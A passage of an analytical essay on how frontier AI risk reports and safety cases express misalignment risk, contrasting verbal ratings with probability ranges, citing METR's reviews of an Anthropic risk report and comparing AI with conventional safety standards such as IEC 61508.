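The August report breaks the risk down by type of misalignment and treats each part as a product of three factors. But it rates the factors in words such as "low" and "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied. A reader could take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and no later event would clearly show that the rating was miscalibrated. A range of probabilities would give outsiders something to check. It would also express the same uncertainty as a verbal rating, which addresses the reasonable concern about false precision when the evidence is mostly expert judgement.

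METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This argument uses the reasoning behind the 3/n rule but includes no count of independent cases or estimate of how many incidents would go unnoticed. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical, concluding that the report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from AI-automated research was very low.

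Standards for conventional systems are more specific. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing, most strongly for systems with the strictest safety requirements. It also recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability. Standards for cars and aircraft software base the amount of safety work on the level of risk, so engineers don't have to justify every target from scratch.

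In 2025, Barrett, Fox and colleagues knew of no comparable standard for frontier AI, nor of any standard guidelines for assessing confidence in its safety cases. Developers therefore have to choose and defend their own targets. The RobotCorp case does not derive its figure of 1 in 10,000, and it lists the missing derivation among its unresolved defeaters.
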